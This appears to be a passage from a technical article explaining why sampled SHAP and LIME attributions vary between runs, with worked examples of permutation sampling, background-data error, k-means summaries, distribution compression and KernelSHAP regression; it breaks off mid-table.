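# Instability of Sampled SHAP Values and Local Surrogate Explanations

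## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what counts as instability

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are widely used to explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both give each input feature a score, called its attribution, for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. People use them mostly on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. In their general form, both methods need only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. They usually estimate the scores from a random sample of such inputs, so a second run on the same case can return different scores, sometimes changing which features rank highest.

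*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP to explain why a neural network trained on German credit records rejected an applicant, called Alice, with high confidence. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same network, application and prediction, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Alice would therefore get a different answer about what to fix before she applies again, depending on the run.

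### From a prediction to a game

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep the values they have in the explained input, while the method treats all the others as absent. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so something has to fill the absent places. In the usual version of SHAP, background data does this: a set of rows, typically from the training data, that supply the missing values. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the completed inputs:

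$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\left(x_S,\; z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\right)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the explained input, $z^{(k)}$ the $k$-th of $K$ background rows, and $\bar S$ the absent features. Suppose an applicant has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. For the coalition that holds only payment history, the program keeps "good", copies savings and loan size from each background row in turn, runs the model on every patched-together application and averages the outputs. With no features present, $v$ is the average output on the background data; with all of them present, it is the prediction itself.

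When feature $i$ joins a coalition, $v$ changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. This is the feature's marginal contribution, and it depends on which features are already there: a good payment history may do little alone and a great deal alongside healthy savings. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Put the features in every possible order, add them one at a time, and take the mean of feature $i$'s marginal contributions. Many orders place the same features ahead of $i$, and grouping those orders gives the usual formula for $d$ features:

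$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features of $S$ come before $i$.

The SHAP values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average output on the background data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that only the Shapley values have this property while also giving a missing feature no credit and never lowering a feature's score when its marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The definition itself is therefore not a source of instability, because it gives exactly one set of values once the model, the input and the value function are fixed.

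### A game with three features

Suppose a model outputs 1 ("approve") for people with both a good payment history (feature 1) and sufficient savings (feature 2), and 0 for everyone else. It ignores the size of the loan (feature 3). The applicant has both a good payment history and sufficient savings, while every background row has neither. The value function is therefore $v(S)=1$ if $S$ contains both feature 1 and feature 2, and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. The three features can be ordered in six ways, and the table gives each feature's marginal contribution in each order.

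| Order of joining | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

Whichever of features 1 and 2 joins later gets the full credit, and each joins later in half the orders, so the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The formula gives the same result. For feature 1, only the coalitions {2} and {2, 3} give a non-zero marginal contribution, and their weights, 1/6 and 1/3, sum to 1/2.

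### Why the methods sample

This game has eight coalitions. A game with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, and the formula for each feature sums over the $2^{d-1}$ that exclude it. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, twenty give more than a million, and thirty give more than a billion. Each coalition requires one model run per background row. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 credit records with ten features, 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card. At the same speed per coalition, covering every coalition of twenty features would take about 1,024 days.

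*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that exploit the structure of linear models and tree ensembles to compute exact values quickly, with no random variation. Brute force also works when there are few features. The R function *permshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features and uses sampling for more. Instability from sampling therefore arises when there are many features and the model has no structure that makes exact computation fast.

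Permutation sampling draws some feature orders at random and averages the marginal contributions over them. In the three-feature game, a single order gives either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), each with probability one half. Both are far from the exact Shapley values, but the average over many draws approaches them. The documentation of the SHAP software library describes a refinement that runs through each order forwards and then backwards. This gives the exact values for this game after one pass, so the game's sampling examples assume the plain version, which draws orders independently.

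Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression of $v(S)$ on which features are present. The coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes all coalitions, but in practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample of coalitions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the older of the two methods. LIME generates random perturbations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a surrogate to the results, with more weight on perturbations close to the input. The surrogate is usually a linear model with only a few features, and its coefficients are the attributions.

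LIME's coefficients are not in general Shapley values, and the raw sizes of the two kinds of score may not be comparable. In the experiments in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), SHAP values were in probability points, while LIME coefficients were slopes per standard deviation of the feature. Both methods have a sample budget, which is the number of coalitions or perturbations they evaluate for one explanation, and their results depend on which ones the random draw includes.

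### Two meanings of instability

Run-to-run stability is agreement between repeated explanations of the same input, with the same model and settings. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of instability from a dataset of dry beans. Three KernelSHAP runs on the same bean did not select the same four features as most relevant.

Robustness to input changes is agreement between the explanations of slightly different inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by searching the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the point $x'$ that makes this ratio largest:

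$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

The ratio divides the distance between the two explanations by the distance between the two inputs. On a synthetic dataset with two features, SHAP and LIME explanations barely changed between neighbouring points when the model was linear, but varied considerably when it was a small neural network. Much of the literature also calls this property "stability", which makes papers on the two subjects easy to confuse.

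Judging robustness requires knowing the run-to-run variation first. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.01 in some feature that does not matter, so that both have exactly the three-feature game above and the same Shapley values. If we explain each with one random order, half the time one applicant gets (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0). The distance between those explanations is about 1.41, and dividing by 0.01 gives a ratio of 141, which looks like very poor robustness but is entirely sampling noise. The inflation grows as the inputs get closer, and searching for the worst neighbour inflates the ratio further because it favours unlucky draws. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no baseline of repeated runs on an unchanged input, so their figures for SHAP and LIME may contain some of this noise. Kelodjou and colleagues call run-to-run stability a necessary condition for robustness.

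Patel's experiments show how much a conclusion can depend on whether changes in an explanation are compared with rerun noise. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict income, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a coarse age band before the model received it, and compared the explanations of 120 people before and after. LIME's attribution for age changed under all six banding schemes, but only two changed it by more than rerunning LIME on the original ages did. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its own rerun noise under all six. Banding changes how the data represents a person rather than slightly perturbing an input, but the same reasoning applies to both. Patel used the same random draws before and after banding, so the other four LIME results show that the effect of banding was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs,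 not that it was absent.

An explanation can be identical on every rerun and still change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and that change may be right. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits first on its second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the model is likely to use entirely different features. A correct explainer should then report different attributions. Rerun noise is also not always present. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) ran SHAP 50 times per input on four datasets and got practically identical attributions every time on two of them. On data like that, sampling noise is unlikely to explain a large difference between neighbours.

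### An estimator's error and a change of target

Two runs can also disagree because they estimate different quantities. Chen and colleagues separate two choices involved in designing every Shapley explainer. The first is how to fill in absent features, which determines the quantity to compute. The second is how to estimate that quantity with a limited number of model evaluations, which determines the error.

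Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split the error further. If $\hat\phi$ is the estimate and $\phi$ the exact vector of Shapley values, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance, the scatter of the runs around their average. The second is the squared bias, the squared distance of that average from the truth. Across 250 runs on one census-income prediction, they found that variance made up nearly all of KernelSHAP's error. Repeated runs can therefore reveal most of the error in this case, but they do not show bias. An estimator that returned (0.6, 0.4, 0) for the three-feature game every time would look perfectly stable but would be wrong.

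Changing the background data can change the Shapley values even without sampling. If every background row is an applicant with sufficient savings and a poor payment history, feature 1 alone is enough to change the output from 0 to 1, feature 2 adds nothing in any order, and the exact Shapley values are (1, 0, 0). These values and the earlier ones are both correct for their own background data, because they compare the applicant with different people. With half the rows of each kind, the exact values are the average of the two, (0.75, 0.25, 0).

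Alice's two explanations fall somewhere between these cases. Each of Hwang and colleagues' reruns drew a new set of 100 background rows, and their software did not fully control the random choice of coalitions, so the disagreement may come from both. The part due to background rows is estimation error if the aim is to compare Alice with the whole training set, because 100 random rows are only a rough sample of it. If the 100 rows are themselves the chosen reference, each new draw changes the quantity being computed. Retraining the model always changes that quantity, and so does changing how LIME weights perturbations by proximity.

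### Measuring agreement

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated random samples. In the three-feature game, permutation sampling with one order gives feature 1 a score of 0 or 1 with equal chance. Every run is therefore 0.5 away from the true value of 0.5, and the standard error is 0.5. Two orders give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the standard error drops to about 0.35. For a real model these probabilities are unknown, so the analyst estimates the standard error from repeated runs. For example, scores of 0.30, 0.34, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.30 for one feature give an estimated standard error of about 0.023.

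Many readers of an explanation look only at the first few features. Top-$k$ Jaccard similarity is the number of features that two top-$k$ lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Alice's two top-three lists share none of six features and score 0. Lists of {income, savings, age} and {income, savings, debt} share two of four and score 0.5. Two top-three lists can score only 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so changing one feature in one of two matching lists lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Hwang and colleagues report the corresponding distance, which is one minus the similarity. Kelodjou and colleagues divide the number of features common to all runs by the number that occur in any run, and got 0.74 for 20 explanations of their bean. That version is stricter, because a feature missing from even one run does not count as shared, and its values are not comparable with averages over pairs of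 runs.

Jaccard similarity ignores order within the list. Kendall rank correlation uses the whole ranking. It is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. Some papers instead use the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs in opposite order, or 1 in this example.

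The two measures can differ widely for the same change. If two runs rank ten features identically except that the first and second swap places, one pair out of 45 has flipped and the Kendall correlation is still 0.96, but the top-1 Jaccard similarity is 0. Neither measure shows whether the swapped features really differ in importance. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 have exactly equal Shapley values. With 1,001 random orders, the standard error of each score is only about 0.016, but an odd number of orders cannot split evenly between the two features, so chance determines which ranks first, and two such runs have different top features half the time.

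## How the numbers of feature orders and background rows set the error

The difference between two SHAP runs depends on the number of sampled feature orders and the number of sampled background rows, which fill in for absent features. Increasing one number does not remove the error that comes from the other.

### Working through an order

Permutation sampling draws a random feature order and works through it from an empty coalition. The program evaluates $v$ with no features present, adds the first feature, evaluates $v$ again, and records the change as that feature's marginal contribution. It then adds the second feature, and so on until all are present. In the three-feature game, the order 3, 1, 2 gives the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, so feature 2, which joins last, gets all the credit. The program repeats this for $m$ orders and averages:

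$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(j)},\qquad \Delta_i^{(j)}=v\bigl(P_i^{(j)}\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(P_i^{(j)}\bigr)$$

Here $P_i^{(j)}$ is the set of features ahead of feature $i$ in the $j$-th order.

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace this kind of sampling to a 1960 analysis of voting in the US electoral college. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with the 2009 version for games in general. One order of $d$ features takes $d+1$ evaluations of $v$, because each intermediate value serves as both the end of one step and the start of the next. Mitchell and colleagues point out that evaluating every marginal contribution from scratch would take about twice as many. If each evaluation runs the model once per background row, 100 orders of 20 features with 100 background rows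 take 210,000 model runs.

The changes along any order add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, so the attributions from a single order have the correct total even if the individual scores are very wrong. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the program has drawn enough orders.

### The standard error

Every order has the same chance of selection, so the expected value of $\Delta_i^{(j)}$ is the Shapley value itself, and the average has no bias. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of feature $i$'s marginal contribution across all possible orders. The draws are independent, so their variances add: the sum of $m$ contributions has variance $m\sigma_i^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, which gives

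$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt m}$$

*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) uses this formula and estimates $\sigma_i$ from the marginal contributions the program has already recorded.

In the three-feature game, the estimate for feature 1 has a standard error of $\sigma_1=0.5$ with one order and $0.5/\sqrt{25}=0.1$ with 25. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 100 orders, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500.

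The number of features, $d$, does not appear in the formula, but it can affect $\sigma_i$, and the computation needed for each order grows in proportion to $d+1$. The number of coalitions grows much faster, so sampling is useful with many features but pointless with three, where there are only six possible orders.

With enough orders, the estimates also follow a normal distribution around the true value. About 95% of runs with 25 orders give feature 1 a score between 0.3 and 0.7. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, checked the approximation on a game with four features, pairing each sampled order with its reverse. The predicted standard deviation closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates, even at 256 samples, the smallest size they tried.

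A user who wants a guarantee instead of an approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of the marginal contributions. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applies it to the same estimator, with training examples in place of features. If $r$ is the range of $v$, the Euclidean error of the whole vector of scores stays within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

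$$m\ge\frac{2r^2d}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

Keeping the error within 0.2 with 95% probability in the three-feature game takes about 720 orders according to this bound and about 50 according to the normal approximation. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every game with the same range, including games whose marginal contributions vary far more.

### Why interactions create the error

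A model is additive if its output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. When feature $i$ joins a coalition in such a model, only its own term changes, from that term's average over the background rows to its value for the explained input. This change is the same whichever features are already present, so $\sigma_i=0$ and one order gives the exact Shapley values. Additivity can depend on the output being explained. For example, logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probability, so sampling feature orders causes error only in explanations of its probabilities.

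Interactions make a feature's marginal contribution depend on its place in the order. Suppose that feature $i$ contributes a fixed amount, plus $w_j$ for every other feature $j$ that is already present. The variance is then

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{6}\sum_j w_j^2+\frac{1}{12}\Bigl(\sum_j w_j\Bigr)^2$$

To derive this, we give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $u$, each other feature is already there with probability $u$, independently of the rest. The first term comes from variation in which other features are there, and the second from variation in when feature $i$ arrives. A single interaction with $w=1$ gives $\sigma_i=0.5$, as in the three-feature game. Ten interactions of 0.1 each give about 0.32, because a feature that arrives late gets nearly all of them and one that arrives early gets almost none. If five are $+0.1$ and five are $-0.1$,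 they largely cancel, and $\sigma_i$ is only about 0.13.

The error also stays within groups of features that interact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if $v$ is a sum of separate games on separate groups of features, every order gives each group its exact total, and only the division within the group is uncertain. In one of their examples, a group of three interacting features has exact Shapley values of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. One order and its reverse gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. Both sets add up to 0.27, but the estimate ranks the second feature above the third instead of below it.

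### How often two features change places

The standard error can be turned into the probability of a wrong ranking. Suppose two features have Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.08, that $\sigma$ is 0.2 for both, and that their errors are independent and normal. The error of the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. A run reverses the pair when this error outweighs the true gap $g=0.02$, which happens with probability

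$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2/m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 100 orders, the difference has a standard error of about 0.028, larger than the gap itself.

| Orders | Standard error of each score | Runs that reverse the pair | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 8% | 14% |
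| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The last column is higher because two runs disagree whenever exactly one of them ranks the pair wrongly. If the same input were explained twice with 100 feature orders, these two features would swap places more than a third of the time, although each score is usually within 0.02 of its true value.

The number of orders needed for a given reliability grows with $(\sigma/g)^2$. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.02, bringing reversals down to 0.2% would take 6,400 orders. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one explanation would then require more than 13 million model runs.

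It is reasonable to assume independent errors when the program draws separate orders for each feature, as Goldwasser and Hooker did in their experiments with this method. A program that scores all features from the same orders produces correlated errors. In the three-feature game, feature 1 gets 1 exactly when feature 2 gets 0, so their errors are always equal and opposite. If the same were true in the ranking example, about 2.3% of runs would still reverse the ranking at 1,600 orders, ten times as many as under independence. Positive correlation would make reversals rarer. To account for correlation of either sign, an analyst can record the difference between the two features' marginal contributions in each order and compute the standard error of that difference.

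### Background rows as a second sample

So far $v$ has been exact, with sampling only in the choice of orders. But $v(S)$ is itself an average over $K$ background rows, and these are often a random sample from a larger dataset. Let $v_k(S)=f(x_S,z^{(k)}_{\bar S})$ be the game that uses only the $k$-th row. Shapley values are linear: the values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for each game, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its values by the same constant. Therefore

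$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(v_k)$$

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls the individual terms single-reference games. Each one explains why the model's output for the applicant differs from its output for one background row, and a SHAP explanation is the average of $K$ such comparisons. If the rows are drawn at random, the attribution is a sample mean with standard error $\tau_i/\sqrt K$, where $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s Shapley value across background rows.

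In the three-feature game, a full dataset with equal numbers of the two kinds of background row gave exact values of (0.75, 0.25, 0), the average of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A random draw of 100 rows might contain 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second, which would give (0.70, 0.30, 0). Evaluating all eight coalitions does not correct this sampling error. Feature 1's value for a single row is 0.5 or 1 with equal chance, so $\tau_1=0.25$ and the standard error with 100 rows is 0.025.

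When a program evaluates $m$ random orders on the same $K$ random rows, the two errors combine:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\bar\sigma_i^2}{m}+\frac{\tau_i^2}{K}+\frac{\gamma_i^2}{mK}$$

Here $\bar\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation across orders after averaging over the full dataset. The last term covers differences between rows in how much the order matters, and it becomes negligible as either sample grows. For feature 1, $\bar\sigma_1$, $\tau_1$ and $\gamma_1$ all happen to equal 0.25, which gives these standard errors:

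| Feature orders | 25 rows | 100 rows | 400 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| 1,600 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| All | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

With 25 background rows, using all feature orders instead of 100 lowers the standard error only from 0.056 to 0.050. Rerunning the program may not reveal the remaining error. If the program keeps the same 25 rows and evaluates all coalitions, every run returns identical scores with the same error.

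Sampling background rows causes error even in an additive model, which has no error from sampling feature orders. In a linear model where feature $i$ has coefficient $w_i$, its Shapley value is $w_i(x_i-\bar z_i)$, where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's mean over the background rows. A new draw of rows changes $\bar z_i$, which shifts the feature's score by the same amount for every applicant.

For a given number of model runs, the error from rows is largest when the program runs every order on every row. The program can instead draw a new random row for each order. In the example above, 2,500 orders, each with its own random row, give feature 1 a standard error of about 0.009, while 25 orders on 100 rows use the same number of model runs and give 0.056. The SHAP library's SamplingExplainer samples from the background data as it runs, so users can supply the whole training set, even a large one,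 according to its documentation.

### What happens with 100 rows or 1,000

Other parts of the library steer users towards small backgrounds. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) quotes a warning from the software that using 110 background rows could make it slow. The paper also quotes an observation by Laberge and colleagues that the library's exact and tree explainers choose 100 rows at random when the supplied dataset has more than 100. Even an explainer that handles coalitions exactly can therefore have sampling error from its background.

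Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this error on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict death in hospital and explained its predictions for another 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds from the training data and recomputed all the explanations. They used DeepExplainer, which passes contributions back through the layers of a network and does not sample coalitions, so the variation came from the background rows. The results therefore don't measure the total error of KernelSHAP or permutation sampling.

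For age, the variance of the absolute SHAP value across the 100 backgrounds at each size, summed over patients, was 153.3 with 100 rows, 22.2 with 500 and 11.2 with 1,000. For heart rate, it was 26.7, 8.9 and 5.2. If the standard error falls as $1/\sqrt K$, the variance should fall tenfold between 100 and 1,000 rows. Across the 21 clinical variables, the reduction ranged from about fivefold for heart rate to almost 23-fold for sodium, with a median of about 13. These results support the rule only approximately, though 100 draws per size could hardly show an exact match.

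Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute SHAP values over all patients. They split each ranking into quarters, computed the Jaccard similarity between corresponding quarters for every pair of backgrounds, and averaged the similarities. The average rose from 0.868 with 100 background rows to 0.924 with 1,000, and the average for the top quarter alone rose from 0.903 to 0.936. Since a quarter holds five or six variables, the top-quarter figures correspond to one variable leaving the top group in roughly 30% of pairs with 100 rows and about 20% with 1,000. Summing over thousands of patients does not average out this noise, because all patients share the same background.

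A stricter score, which counts neighbouring variables that appear in the same order in both rankings, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. Group membership was thus much more stable than the order within groups. By both measures, the top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle two, and the paper concludes that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably. Part of the difference in Jaccard similarity may arise because a variable can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one.

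The paper recommends using as many background rows as the user has time to compute. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so timing a trial with 100 rows shows how long 1,000 would take. The paper covers one dataset and one network, and it does not determine how many rows are enough. That number will differ between models because $\tau_i$ does. The repeated-run study by Hwang and colleagues suggests that even 1,000 rows can be too few for a stable top three. On a consumer-credit dataset with ten features, where the KernelSHAP runs covered every coalition, two runs had different top-three sets in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600.

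### Summarising the background with k-means

The library's warning about slow run times suggests using either a random sample or a k-means summary for the background rows. K-means divides the dataset into $K$ clusters of similar rows and represents each cluster by its centre, the average of its rows. The centres tend to be similar each time the same data is clustered, so the explanations barely change between runs.

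However, replacing the background rows with cluster centres changes the Shapley values. Hwang and colleagues explain that the library rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value that occurs in the data for that feature. The resulting row may have a combination of values that no real person has. More importantly, the model's output at a cluster's centre need not equal its average output over the cluster.

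Suppose everyone in the background data for the three-feature game has a poor payment history, and 60% have sufficient savings. The exact Shapley values are (0.8, 0.2, 0). A summary with one centre rounds savings to "sufficient" and gives (1, 0, 0) on every run, an error of 0.2 in each of the first two scores. Two centres would separate the two savings groups, and weighting them 60 to 40 would restore the exact values. KernelSHAP weights centres by cluster size, but according to Hwang and colleagues, the library's permutation method weights them equally, which would give (0.75, 0.25, 0).

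Replacing the background rows with cluster centres barely changes a linear model's Shapley values. These values depend on the background rows only through the feature means, and centres weighted by cluster size preserve those means, apart from rounding. The distortion comes from thresholds, curves and interactions inside clusters, which are often the reason for using a complex model.

On the consumer-credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared KernelSHAP explanations based on 100 background rows with explanations based on the full training set. For a decision tree, the set of top three features differed from the full-background set in 89% of comparisons when the background was k-means centres, but in only 6% when it was random rows. The k-means explanations were still more consistent from run to run. Unless the analyst deliberately chose the centres as the reference, the difference is bias,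 which repeated runs do not reveal.

### Choosing representative rows

Distribution compression tries to reduce the variation without changing the target. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small set of real rows whose averages match those of the full dataset. It measures the match by the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)=\sup_{\lVert h\rVert\le 1}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_p\,h(X)-\mathbb{E}_q\,h(X)\bigr|$$

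where $p$ is the full dataset, $q$ the selected rows, and $h$ ranges over a large class of smooth functions. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two averages for any function in the class. Since $v(S)$ is an average over background rows, a selection that preserves averages should also preserve $v$. The target remains the explanation based on the full dataset.

The paper supports this by proving that the error in $v(S)$ is at most the largest absolute model output times an estimate of the discrepancy. The proof replaces the integral of the squared output with the square of its maximum, which is valid if the feature space has a volume of at most one, as it does when all features lie between 0 and 1. This worst-case bound is a reason to try the method, but it can't be used to predict how much the method will help.

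Baniecki and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. Their reference was explanations based on each full validation set, though they shortened the largest sets to limit computation. They compared random backgrounds with compressed ones of the same size, repeating each procedure 33 times. On four of the datasets, compression lowered the average error of KernelSHAP by 38% to 40% and that of permutation sampling by 27% to 45%. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, KernelSHAP's error fell from 67 to 41 on the paper's scale, and its standard deviation between repeats fell from 15 to 7. Compressing 20,000 rows took less than a second.

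The paper also tested k-medoids, a clustering method that selects real rows, on gradient-based explanations of neural networks. It often gave larger errors than compression, and it did not consistently match the full distribution better than random sampling did. Choosing real rows is therefore not enough, because the selected rows also have to occur in the right proportions.

Because random-sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of rows, matching a 40% reduction in error would take about 2.8 times as many random rows. This agrees with the paper's estimate that random sampling needs two to three times as many rows to match compression. Compression therefore saves many model runs but improves rankings only to a limited extent. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.02, cutting the error by 40% would lower the share of reversed runs from 24% to 12%.

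Hwang and colleagues found a similarly limited effect when they explained a neural network with 100 background rows. On the consumer-credit data, two runs had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons with random rows and 32.0% with compressed rows. Compression did not help on two much smaller datasets, where such changes were already rare. The rate was 4.4% with random rows and 4.9% with compressed rows for German credit records, and 5.9% and 7.3% for diabetes records.

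## How KernelSHAP's regression behaves with few coalitions

Well-chosen background rows make each value $v(S)$ more accurate, but KernelSHAP's regression still estimates the Shapley values from a limited number of coalitions. KernelSHAP uses every evaluated coalition to estimate all the scores, whereas each marginal contribution in permutation sampling informs the score of only one feature. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, attribute KernelSHAP's greater efficiency to this difference. But with a small sample of coalitions, the regression may be poorly determined or have no unique solution.

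### The regression problem

The regression approximates $v$ by a sum. It starts from the baseline $v(\emptyset)$ and adds a coefficient $\beta_i$ for each feature that is present. KernelSHAP chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq D}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

subject to the constraint

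$$\sum_{i\in D}\beta_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

The constraint makes the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. It corresponds to an infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions, where the formula for $\mu$ divides by zero. Some software uses a very large finite weight instead. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, mention a value of one million. Either way, the total is exactly or very nearly right, however few coalitions the program samples.

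The weights $\mu(S)$, known as the Shapley kernel, are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. With three features, all six coalitions between empty and full have the same weight, 1/3.

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the standard algorithm draws $n$ of them with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$. The draw already favours the heavily weighted coalitions, so the regression then counts each draw equally. Covert and Lee write a coalition as a vector $c$ with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. They define

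$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n c_jc_j^\top,\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n c_j\bigl(v(c_j)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)$$

and derive the solution

$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(D)+v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The matrix $\hat A$ records how often each feature, and each pair of features, was present in the sample. The vector $\hat b$ records the model's outputs for the sampled coalitions. A new draw changes both.

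Two runs can give different explanations even when only the matrix differs. In the three-feature game, the model approves an applicant only if features 1 and 2 are both present, and it ignores feature 3. Suppose one run draws {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, and another draws {1}, {2} and {2, 3}. All of these coalitions have value 0, so $\hat b$ is zero in both runs. But the first run gives (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the second gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), because feature 3 appears with feature 1 in the first run and with feature 2 in the second. Both runs also give half the credit to feature 3, even though the model ignores it.

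### What two coalitions can do

Two coalitions can be enough to fit three coefficients, because the constraint supplies a third equation. If a run draws {1} and {1, 3}, which both have value 0, the best fit has $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_1+\beta_3=0$. The coefficients must sum to 1, so $\beta_2=1$ and the result is (0, 1, 0). Feature 2 gets all the credit even though neither sampled coalition includes it. If the run draws {2} and {2, 3} instead, the result is (1, 0, 0) by the same reasoning.

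A close fit to a few coalitions does not show that an explanation is accurate. Both fits reproduce their sampled values perfectly. With all six coalitions, the regression gives the exact Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 0), but its squared errors add up to 1 because no sum of separate feature scores can reproduce an interaction.

There are 15 ways to choose two different coalitions from the six:

| Result | Number of choices | Example |
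|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | {2} and {2, 3} |
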